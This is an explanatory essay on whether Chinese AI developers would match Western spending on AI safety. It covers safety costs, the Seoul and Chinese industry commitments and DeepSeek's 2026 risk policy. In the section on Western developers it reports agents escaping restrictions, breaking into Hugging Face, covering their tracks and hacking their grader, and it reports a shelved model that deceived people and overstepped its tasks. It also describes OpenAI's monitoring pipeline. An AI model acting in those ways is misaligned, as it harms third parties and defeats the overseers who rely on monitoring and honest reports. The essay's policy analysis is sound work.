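# Would Chinese AI developers and the Chinese government match Western spending on AI safety?

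## What would it mean for China to match Western safety costs?

AI safety work is what AI developers do to keep their models from causing serious harm. People might use a model to plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, for example. An AI system might also act against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop, which is called loss of control. Safety work takes money, computing power, staff and time, and it can make a product less useful. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of the frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Their closest competitors are Chinese, so when someone proposes that Western developers take on slower or more expensive safety work, a standard reply is that Chinese developers would not do the same.

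According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, fear of losing an AI race to China dates from 2017, when China's State Council set out a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz argued that the United States should "outrace them in innovation" instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects this and many similar statements. A year later President Donald Trump called off the signing of an order on government testing of AI models, hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a slimmer version on 2 June 2026, as Matt Sheehan (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson,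 said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

### The argument from foreign competition

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Safety work costs a developer something.
2. A developer that pays falls behind one that does not.
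3. Chinese developers would not pay.
4. So Western safety rules would hand Chinese developers the lead without making AI any safer.

In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that America must slow AI development but can do so only if China does too, and China won't, so America can't.

The discussion below tests the argument's third step, the claim about what Chinese developers would do, but the argument could also fail at the claim that whoever pays for safety falls behind. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates how large that effect would be. It puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, at about $5 million and $15 million. It then allows $25 million for a large company to do similar work itself, compared with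 $25 billion to $75 billion to train a next-generation model, so testing would add at most about 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told the author that complexity, personnel and delay would bring the true figure nearer 1%, and he adds another 1% for the rules that safety advocates might ask for next. If the United States has ten times China's computing power, a 2% surcharge would leave it able to train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of 10 times.

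The estimate is rough. A reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, objects that the big companies already spend heavily on evaluation, monitoring and research into model behaviour, so the cost of complying with a safety rule is hard to separate from the cost of making a good product. The 2% also applies only to a fairly cheap set of rules, which would require developers to publish a safety policy, run tests, report incidents and perhaps submit to audits. A deliberate slowdown would cost far more. Still, China's record gives some reason to doubt that regulation means falling behind. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, points out that China has had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years and largely caught up with the United States in the same period. He does not think the regulations caused this, only that they did not prevent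 it.

The value of the lead is also disputed. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, argue that knowledge about AI leaks too fast for a lead to last. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues instead that democracies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chip exports, and that a neck-and-neck race would push companies on both sides to release models without prudent safety measures. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it writes about, so its paper is advocacy as well as analysis. If the paper is right about the race, though, what Chinese developers do about safety considerably affects how much safety work Western developers can do and still compete.

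### What there is to pay for

"Safety cost" here means whatever a developer gives up to make a model safer. It takes several quite different forms:

- Oversight during training. People, often with a second AI model to help them, check what a model is learning to do, for example by reading samples of its work to see whether it solved a task or cheated. This takes skilled staff and computing power, and it can slow the training.
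- Testing before release. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, specialists find out whether a model can help with serious harm or act dangerously by itself. They might set it to break into a copy of a power company's network.
- Safeguards, which stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A filter that blocks questions about growing a pathogen will also turn away some legitimate biologists.
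- Delay. Trump's June 2026 order created a voluntary programme in which the government tests powerful new models thirty days before their public release. A developer that holds a finished model for those thirty days loses a month of sales.
- Restricted access. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional skill at finding flaws in software, to selected partners only. A developer that widens access in steps, with checks before each step, is making a staged release.
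- Withholding a model altogether. A developer that finishes a model, sees in testing that it deceives its users and shelves it may lose most of what it spent on the training.

These costs differ enormously. On the Astral Codex Ten figures, shelving a finished model could cost a thousand times as much as testing it. A developer might therefore match its rivals on testing for years without ever coming close on shelving models, so a single yes or no about "safety spending" would be misleading.

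These costs also differ in how visible they are to outsiders. Anyone can put harmful requests to a released model and count the refusals, read the test results a developer publishes, or note when a model came out and who could use it. Oversight during training happens inside the company, and hardly any developer, Western or Chinese, lets outsiders see it. Nearly all the public evidence therefore concerns testing, safeguards and release decisions. Anthropic may become an exception. Its head, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, partly so that they can help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Until they publish their findings, and until someone has similar access to a Chinese company, outsiders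 can't tell whether Chinese developers spend more or less than Western ones on oversight during training. This gap matters because some safety proposals call for expensive oversight of that kind.

### The Chinese developers and their regulators

Five Chinese companies matter most. DeepSeek, a start-up led by Liang Wenfeng, shook American technology stocks in early 2025 with models that came close to the best American ones. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported in November that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao.

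Several state bodies regulate Chinese AI developers. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, registers generative AI services before the public may use them. A standards committee, TC260, writes the technical standards for cybersecurity and AI safety that turn broad legal duties into specific tests. The Ministry of Science and Technology helps set research policy and research ethics rules.

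According to Thompson, observers are now less certain that Chinese companies care mainly about useful products and have little interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that outperforms human experts in every field. In a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, Liang came across as devoted to building AGI, and Moonshot also names it as a goal. The harder a company pushes towards AGI, the more its progress would be hindered by precautions such as delaying or withholding models, but the more reason it also has to worry about losing control of them.

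### Why open weights change the value of a safeguard

Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run or alter the model without going through the developer. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which within a day led a widely watched ranking for one kind of programming, as The Wire China reported. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) contrasts such releases with the practice of the larger American companies, which generally keep their weights private and charge for access.

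A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block an account, add a filter when someone finds a gap, or withdraw the model. None of these measures works on a copy in someone else's data centre. Refusals built into the model remain in downloaded copies, but users can train them away, which is one of the main complaints about Chinese releases in Anthropic's paper. The same sum spent on safeguards therefore buys less protection in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

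Two developers could therefore spend equally on safeguards and get very unequal results. Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall the weights once they are out. Keeping the weights closed is itself a safety measure, but the drawbacks for a Chinese company would partly be political. The day after Kimi K3 appeared, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open-source AI. In the same address he called for AI systems to remain under human control, so Chinese policy gives companies reasons both to release weights and to withhold them. Company practice is also unsettled. In May Anthropic observed that Chinese labs seemed to be moving towards keeping their best models closed, but two months later Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model.

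### Three senses of "match"

A Chinese developer could match a Western one by making the same promises, such as by signing the Seoul commitments, voluntary pledges on frontier AI safety that companies first announced in May 2024. It could also do comparable work, running similar tests and holding back similar models, whether or not it had signed anything. Or the law could compel it to match. People who argue about China often confuse these meanings, and a company can easily match in one sense but not another.

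Consider a Chinese company that launched a chatbot in 2025. Under a regulation in force since mid-2023 it had to register the model with the government and put thousands of questions to it on sensitive topics, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. The model had to answer at least 90% of them correctly. The company also had to screen its training data. In the early days of these rules, Sheehan writes, some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI. That is a real cost, and the law imposed it. By contrast, the American federal programme of June 2026 is voluntary. Yet the main purpose of the Chinese regulation was to keep chatbots within the state's controls on information. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Anthropic's paper counts no published evaluation from any of the 13 top Chinese labs as of 2025, and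 only three of the 13 had published any safety results at all. So the company could satisfy a stricter law than any its American competitors faced while showing no work on biological weapons. (The count covers what labs published. Some may have tested and kept quiet.)

The Western side of the comparison needs the same care, since Western companies differ among themselves and have weakened some of their own commitments. Equal costs also don't guarantee equal safety, because labs can copy each other's methods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that other companies will adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and think they can "piggyback" on American work on alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) and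 security. A Chinese lab that copies a published method gets some of the safety at a fraction of the price, but it still has to test each new model and accept the delay itself if it decides to wait.

### Matching now and matching on conditions

Chinese developers might already bear comparable safety costs unprompted, or they might bear them only if Western developers did so first or the two governments made an agreement. Reciprocity is conditional matching, in which one side bears a safety cost because, and as long as, the other bears a comparable one. It depends on verification, a means of checking, without relying on the other side's word, that it is bearing the cost.

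A company can adopt some safety measures unilaterally and make others conditional on its rivals, as Anthropic has done. In September 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, committed it to embedded evaluators regardless of what others did, and left coordination with China as a separate and harder step. On 6 December he wrote that the American industry should not pause AI development except as part of a global move that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low", adding "but we should try". If a Chinese executive said that China should pause only if the United States did, many Americans would take it as proof that China will not make sacrifices for safety.

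What Chinese developers have done so far is therefore good evidence about unprompted matching, but much weaker evidence about conditional matching. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and every country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A developer under that pressure may decline to match today but be willing to do so under an agreement, though it may also sign an agreement and cheat.

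The Chinese reaction to Amodei's September essay shows how hard the two are to tell apart from outside. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the essay "fearmongering", and some American observers concluded that Beijing had rejected cooperation on safety outright. Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, read the response differently. Amodei had coupled the slowdown with a call for tighter chip controls on China, and official critics overwhelmingly objected to what he said about China and hardly addressed the slowdown. In the wider Chinese technology and policy community, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism about his motives and about whether the plan could work. The community as a whole was not embracing a slowdown, but some influential people told them in conversation that they were interested in one. This is weak evidence of willingness, but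 it also falls short of the flat refusal that the argument from foreign competition assumes.

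## What do Western developers pay for safety, and is that standard holding?

Western AI developers do not publish safety budgets, so the Western standard has to be inferred from scattered disclosures. Most of these come from OpenAI and Anthropic and date from the second half of 2026.

### The figures that exist

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the most precise figure, an estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Since August 2026 the company has monitored its more capable models throughout any training or testing in which they use tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and whatever they can see of its reasoning. If a serious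 security breach looks likely, the system pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

That share isn't directly comparable with the 0.1% to 2% in the Astral Codex Ten essay, which is a share of the cost of training a model. But in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, much of the computing power goes to running the model. Close oversight of training may therefore cost far more than testing a finished model.

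Fewer figures are available for staff. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment and other safety work. The size of this sacrifice is hard to judge without knowing how many people stayed on those teams, and outsiders have no comparable count for other companies. Outsiders also don't know how Western developers divide their computing power between safety and other work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose this split and let an independent auditor check it.

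Testing time before release varies from model to model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. The company's safety framework (a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them) then required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the "critical" rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Yet OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September, at most five weeks after the first warning. On that day, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described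 the strain that Astra's popularity was putting on the company's computers.

Outside evaluators gained much closer access to Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn. Seven experts judged evidence up to 3 June for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished testing one model only "after some period of broad internal use" by its staff. In October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff the employee-like access Amodei had promised in September. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. The four publish independently, although OpenAI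 can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Both companies are probably giving up more secrecy than money.

### The 2026 incidents

Much of this effort followed failures. In spring 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) took over a defunct German software wiki. They posted about 18,000 times and shared ways to get around their restrictions, according to Khalid's *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose the episode, and evidence of it emerged only in early September, Fortune (2026) reported.

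In the summer, nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and covered their tracks. Amodei wrote in September that they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work. He said similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In early August Meta disclosed that one of its unreleased models had hacked another organisation's system. Outside testing, itself a safety measure, made this possible. An independent testing company working with Meta had misconfigured its set-up and let the model reach the internet, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

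OpenAI's main loss from the Hugging Face incident was time. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed each project to decide whether it could safely resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release next, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for the cost. It also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had missed some runs in which models used tools.

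Khalid points out that neither the wiki takeover nor the Hugging Face breach involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that Western laboratories are safer because they spend more, but it is much weaker evidence that Chinese laboratories are safer. The wiki episode stayed out of public view for months at a company that publishes a lot about safety, and a Chinese company that publishes less could have had similar trouble without anyone outside knowing.

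### Models and training runs held back

Restricting Mythos Preview was costly for Anthropic. The model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and web browser, and it wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic gave it a limited release in April and offered the public no version until Claude Fable 5 in June. Nobody outside the company can say how much revenue it gave up in those two months.

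OpenAI made a different sacrifice in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September). It had planned to release the model in October, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it delayed its next release by two months at most. If the company could reuse some of the work on the shelved model, it also did not lose the whole cost of training.

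On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, the delay could use up 12% to 23% of the lead.

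However, METR reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If that pace held, a year with all work stopped for six weeks would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed, and the delay affects only pretraining. So Anthropic has accepted a real disadvantage relative to its rivals, but its models are still improving faster than before.

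Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a developer is holding back out of caution or necessity. In September, as OpenAI's head Sam Altman talked to staff about a safety pause, the company stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription because it was short of computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is sceptical of Amodei's claim that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He writes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances.

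### Pause commitments that depend on competitors

Companies were taking on some new costs, but they were also dropping earlier safety commitments. Anthropic's original 2023 safety framework committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive, quoted by Semafor, explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

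In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and of the recommendations it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If one developer paused while others went on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do about "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

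- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. This holds only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case themselves, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.
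- If a competitor adopts a markedly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so but will not necessarily delay.

In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay if several developers are close together and one of them has weak protections. People who object that China would not match Western safety work describe roughly this situation. A single careless competitor, Chinese or American, would release Anthropic from its promise to delay in step with its rivals.

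The other large developers have moved in a similar direction, according to the Future of Life Institute's panel. One reviewer said OpenAI's framework "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors". Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has also backed away from its own. The panel called on Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore theirs. The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023, so it was likely to judge developers harshly, but Anthropic's own text supports its main point.

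Even after the February retreat, Anthropic delayed its training run in November without waiting for anyone else. But a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, so competitors in China or elsewhere have little to rely on.

### Slowing down only together

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. The head of Google DeepMind has also said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that every such call required well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company offered to pause first, and none defined what would start or end a pause or who would decide.

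The proposals have since become a little more concrete. In a policy statement, OpenAI promises to work for compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories individually adopt "common limits", based partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives the company's own figures for this measure. He welcomed the idea but pointed out drawbacks, and the measure does not capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Neither company has bound itself to a particular limit.

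Whether developers should wait for China depends partly on how long a slowdown would have to last. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, and he calls an outright pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so some agreement with China is likely to be necessary. But he wants American developers to pause AI research first, partly to show China they are serious, and then negotiate.

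### What the law requires

Western developers took the most expensive steps of 2026 under policies they wrote themselves, but their legal duties are growing. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. California has a transparency law for frontier AI, and an Illinois law provides for independent audits.

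OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company meets the European and Californian rules. OpenAI leaves practices that go beyond the law to a separate document, its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it slowed work on Astra.

The American government has also forced a developer to withdraw a model. In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it under an export-control directive that cited national security. Anthropic restored access worldwide on 1 July. The government later placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model. A developer loses sales during a suspension, as it does during a voluntary delay, but this was an emergency measure against one product, and a developer could not have planned its safety work around it.

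Both companies want the law to go further. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Amodei's November essay calls for government to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

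### The Western companies that do least

Judging Western developers by OpenAI and Anthropic alone would overstate how much they do on safety. xAI, Elon Musk's company, has published a safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute's panel found no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Mistral, the leading European developer, has not published a framework, and its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. The panel gave failing grades to both, along with one Chinese company. It worked mainly from public documents, and neither xAI nor Mistral answered the institute's survey, so either may do more than it discloses. Going by the public record, a Chinese company could match Mistral without publishing a safety framework, but to match OpenAI it would have to give outside assessors access and be willing to shelve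 a finished model.

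## What have Chinese developers promised, and have they kept the promises?

Three Chinese companies, like Mistral, have broken a promise to produce a safety framework. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to produce a framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework was to cover how the company would assess the risks of its frontier models, the thresholds at which severe risks would become "intolerable", and how the company would keep risks below them. The most demanding promise is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep its risks below the thresholds (full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

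The commitments let companies choose their own thresholds and change their approach if they publicly explain why. Companies can also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. No one enforces the commitments, but outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework.

Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers had approached others before the summit, and doubts that the rest stayed away simply for lack of interest. Two more Chinese companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline: MiniMax, which makes language models and character chatbots, and 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. MLex (2025) reported that the American companies Nvidia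 and Magic signed up at the same time, bringing the total to 20. DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed by the summer of 2026.

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

In December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued its own AI Safety Commitments. Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired them, because the wording is so close in places. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the first 17 signatories, which include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud business, as well as all three Chinese companies on the Seoul list.

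Moonshot is on neither list.

The two documents compare as follows:

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them and give examples | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Testing | Assess severe risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training; consider outside evaluations | Have experts attack each model before release or update to find its weaknesses; give priority to reasoning and to reliability in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law |
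| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 and report on how the company carries it out | Disclose safety measures; tell the public about capabilities, limitations and potential risks |
| If risks stay too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | No promise |
| Open-weight models | No specific promise | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |
| Data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased model weights from theft and insiders | Guard training data against tampering, encrypt operational data and run regular penetration tests |

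The Chinese text is more detailed on data security and at least mentions open-weight models, but it leaves out the promise not to release a dangerous model. A signatory could set a baseline, find in testing that its new model fell short, and release it anyway without breaking any clause, provided it told the public about the risks. Signatories also don't promise to publish a safety framework. The list of fields for testing suggests the drafters were thinking mainly about whether a model would give a hospital or a bank reliable answers, and much less about whether it could help someone make a weapon.

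Singer suggests the omission was political. The Chinese government had cracked down hard on technology companies during the pandemic and wanted to show that it now welcomed AI, so strict red lines could have looked like more overregulation.

### The July 2025 version

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, presented an expanded version of the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. It did so in the name of CnAISDA, a new network of Chinese AI safety institutions. The expanded version added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a promise to assess how people might misuse AI "in frontier fields" and in high-risk situations.

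The December 2024 text had asked companies to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, which was the closest it came to addressing loss of control. The July revision dropped that phrase, and it still contains no thresholds for severe risk and no promise to withhold a model.

Sources disagree about whether DeepSeek joined the second round. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by Elmgren, Singer and Guest (AI Frontiers, October 2025), described it as "conspicuously absent". The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index lists it as a signatory. The published text has no list of signatories, so the two sources may only differ about what counts as joining. Either way, DeepSeek's supposed refusal is poor evidence that it had lost interest in safety.

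### Who has kept the Seoul promise

Elmgren, Singer and Guest found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list of the frameworks that companies have published, shows how patchy:

| Where signatories are based | Signed | Published a safety framework | Have not |
|---|---|---|---|
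| North America and Europe | 13 | 10 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral |
| South Korea and the United Arab Emirates | 4 | 2 | Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | 3 | 0 | Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI |

IBM has published only a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its own devices. Three companies are too few to support much generalisation about China. A lack of resources would be a weak excuse for them, though, since Magic is also a start-up and has published a policy.

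Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Z.ai's framework in November 2025 as published and partly in force. The institute's July 2026 edition lists no published framework for Z.ai, and METR agrees, so the earlier entry was probably a mistake. Unless one of the three companies has published a framework since those checks, all three are 22 months late as of December 2026.

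The July 2026 index also found no framework at Alibaba or DeepSeek. People often cite this alongside Z.ai's failure, but neither company broke a promise, because neither had signed the Seoul commitments to publish one. The lack of a framework is still a gap in their safety work.

Western companies did much better at publishing safety frameworks than at making firm commitments in them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%. The study found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

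The leading Western companies' retreat from their pause commitments also weakens the hardest part of the Seoul promise. Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic might not delay a dangerous model if a careless rival is close behind. That is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge "not to develop or deploy" such a model, which makes no exception for what competitors do. But the Seoul text lets signatories revise their approach if they give public reasons, as Anthropic did, so the company can argue that it has followed the wording of the promise.

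### Who has kept the Chinese promises

Compliance with the Chinese commitments is harder to judge because outsiders can check so little of what they contain. Signatories commit to having a team responsible for safety, and the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Z.ai and Alibaba slightly higher grades for having one. In July 2025, DeepSeek and other large signatories reportedly described how they had carried out the December 2024 version. CAICT said that month that it would use disclosure and testing to help put the new version into practice.

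Chinese developers have a poor record on disclosure. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, seven of which are among the 17 signatories. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, and just nine of the results were available by launch. This does not quite prove a breach, because some of the models came out before any company had signed the commitments, and the commitments ask companies to disclose risks and safety measures, not test results as such. Still, companies that took the promise of transparency seriously would surely have published more.

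### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing severe risks from its models. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will decide separately whether to offer a model on its own servers and whether to release its weights. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* for the Chinese business news service Yicai, adds that DeepSeek will test every model it intends to open, and will do so without the filters that protect its hosted service.

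The rules for releasing weights depend on how a model compares with what other developers have already put out. DeepSeek makes the comparison in each area of risk:

- L1: the model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model available. DeepSeek may release the weights once the model has passed the applicable safety tests.
- L2: the model equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the best closed ones. DeepSeek must also analyse how close it comes to the company's red lines and put safeguards in place, and an internal ethics committee must approve the release.
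- L3: the model equals or beats the best closed models. DeepSeek may release the weights only if its analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and it must record that margin internally.

If a model's risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

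On paper, this brings DeepSeek closer to meeting the Seoul pledge than any of the three Chinese companies that signed it. DeepSeek has named the severe risks it will look for and said when it will refuse to release a model. But the conditions reported so far cover only release, while the pledge also covers development.

Tying the tiers to competitors' models is a more serious weakness. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is slightly better at cyberattacks than any open-weight rival. That puts it in L2, so the red-line analysis and the committee's approval are compulsory. If Moonshot then releases the weights of a stronger model, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs neither, although it is as dangerous as before. Withholding a model does little good once people can download a better one, but if several companies reason this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify. Anthropic's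 conditional promise to delay has much the same flaw.

Outsiders will also struggle to see whether DeepSeek follows the policy. The ethics committee has at least seven members, from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It invites outside experts only when it sees a need, and DeepSeek records the safety margin for its most capable models internally. Liu doubts whether companies will strictly keep safety promises they wrote themselves once these conflict with commercial interests. The article came out the day after DeepSeek published its policy, before any such conflict had publicly tested it.

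### Why promise and then not publish?

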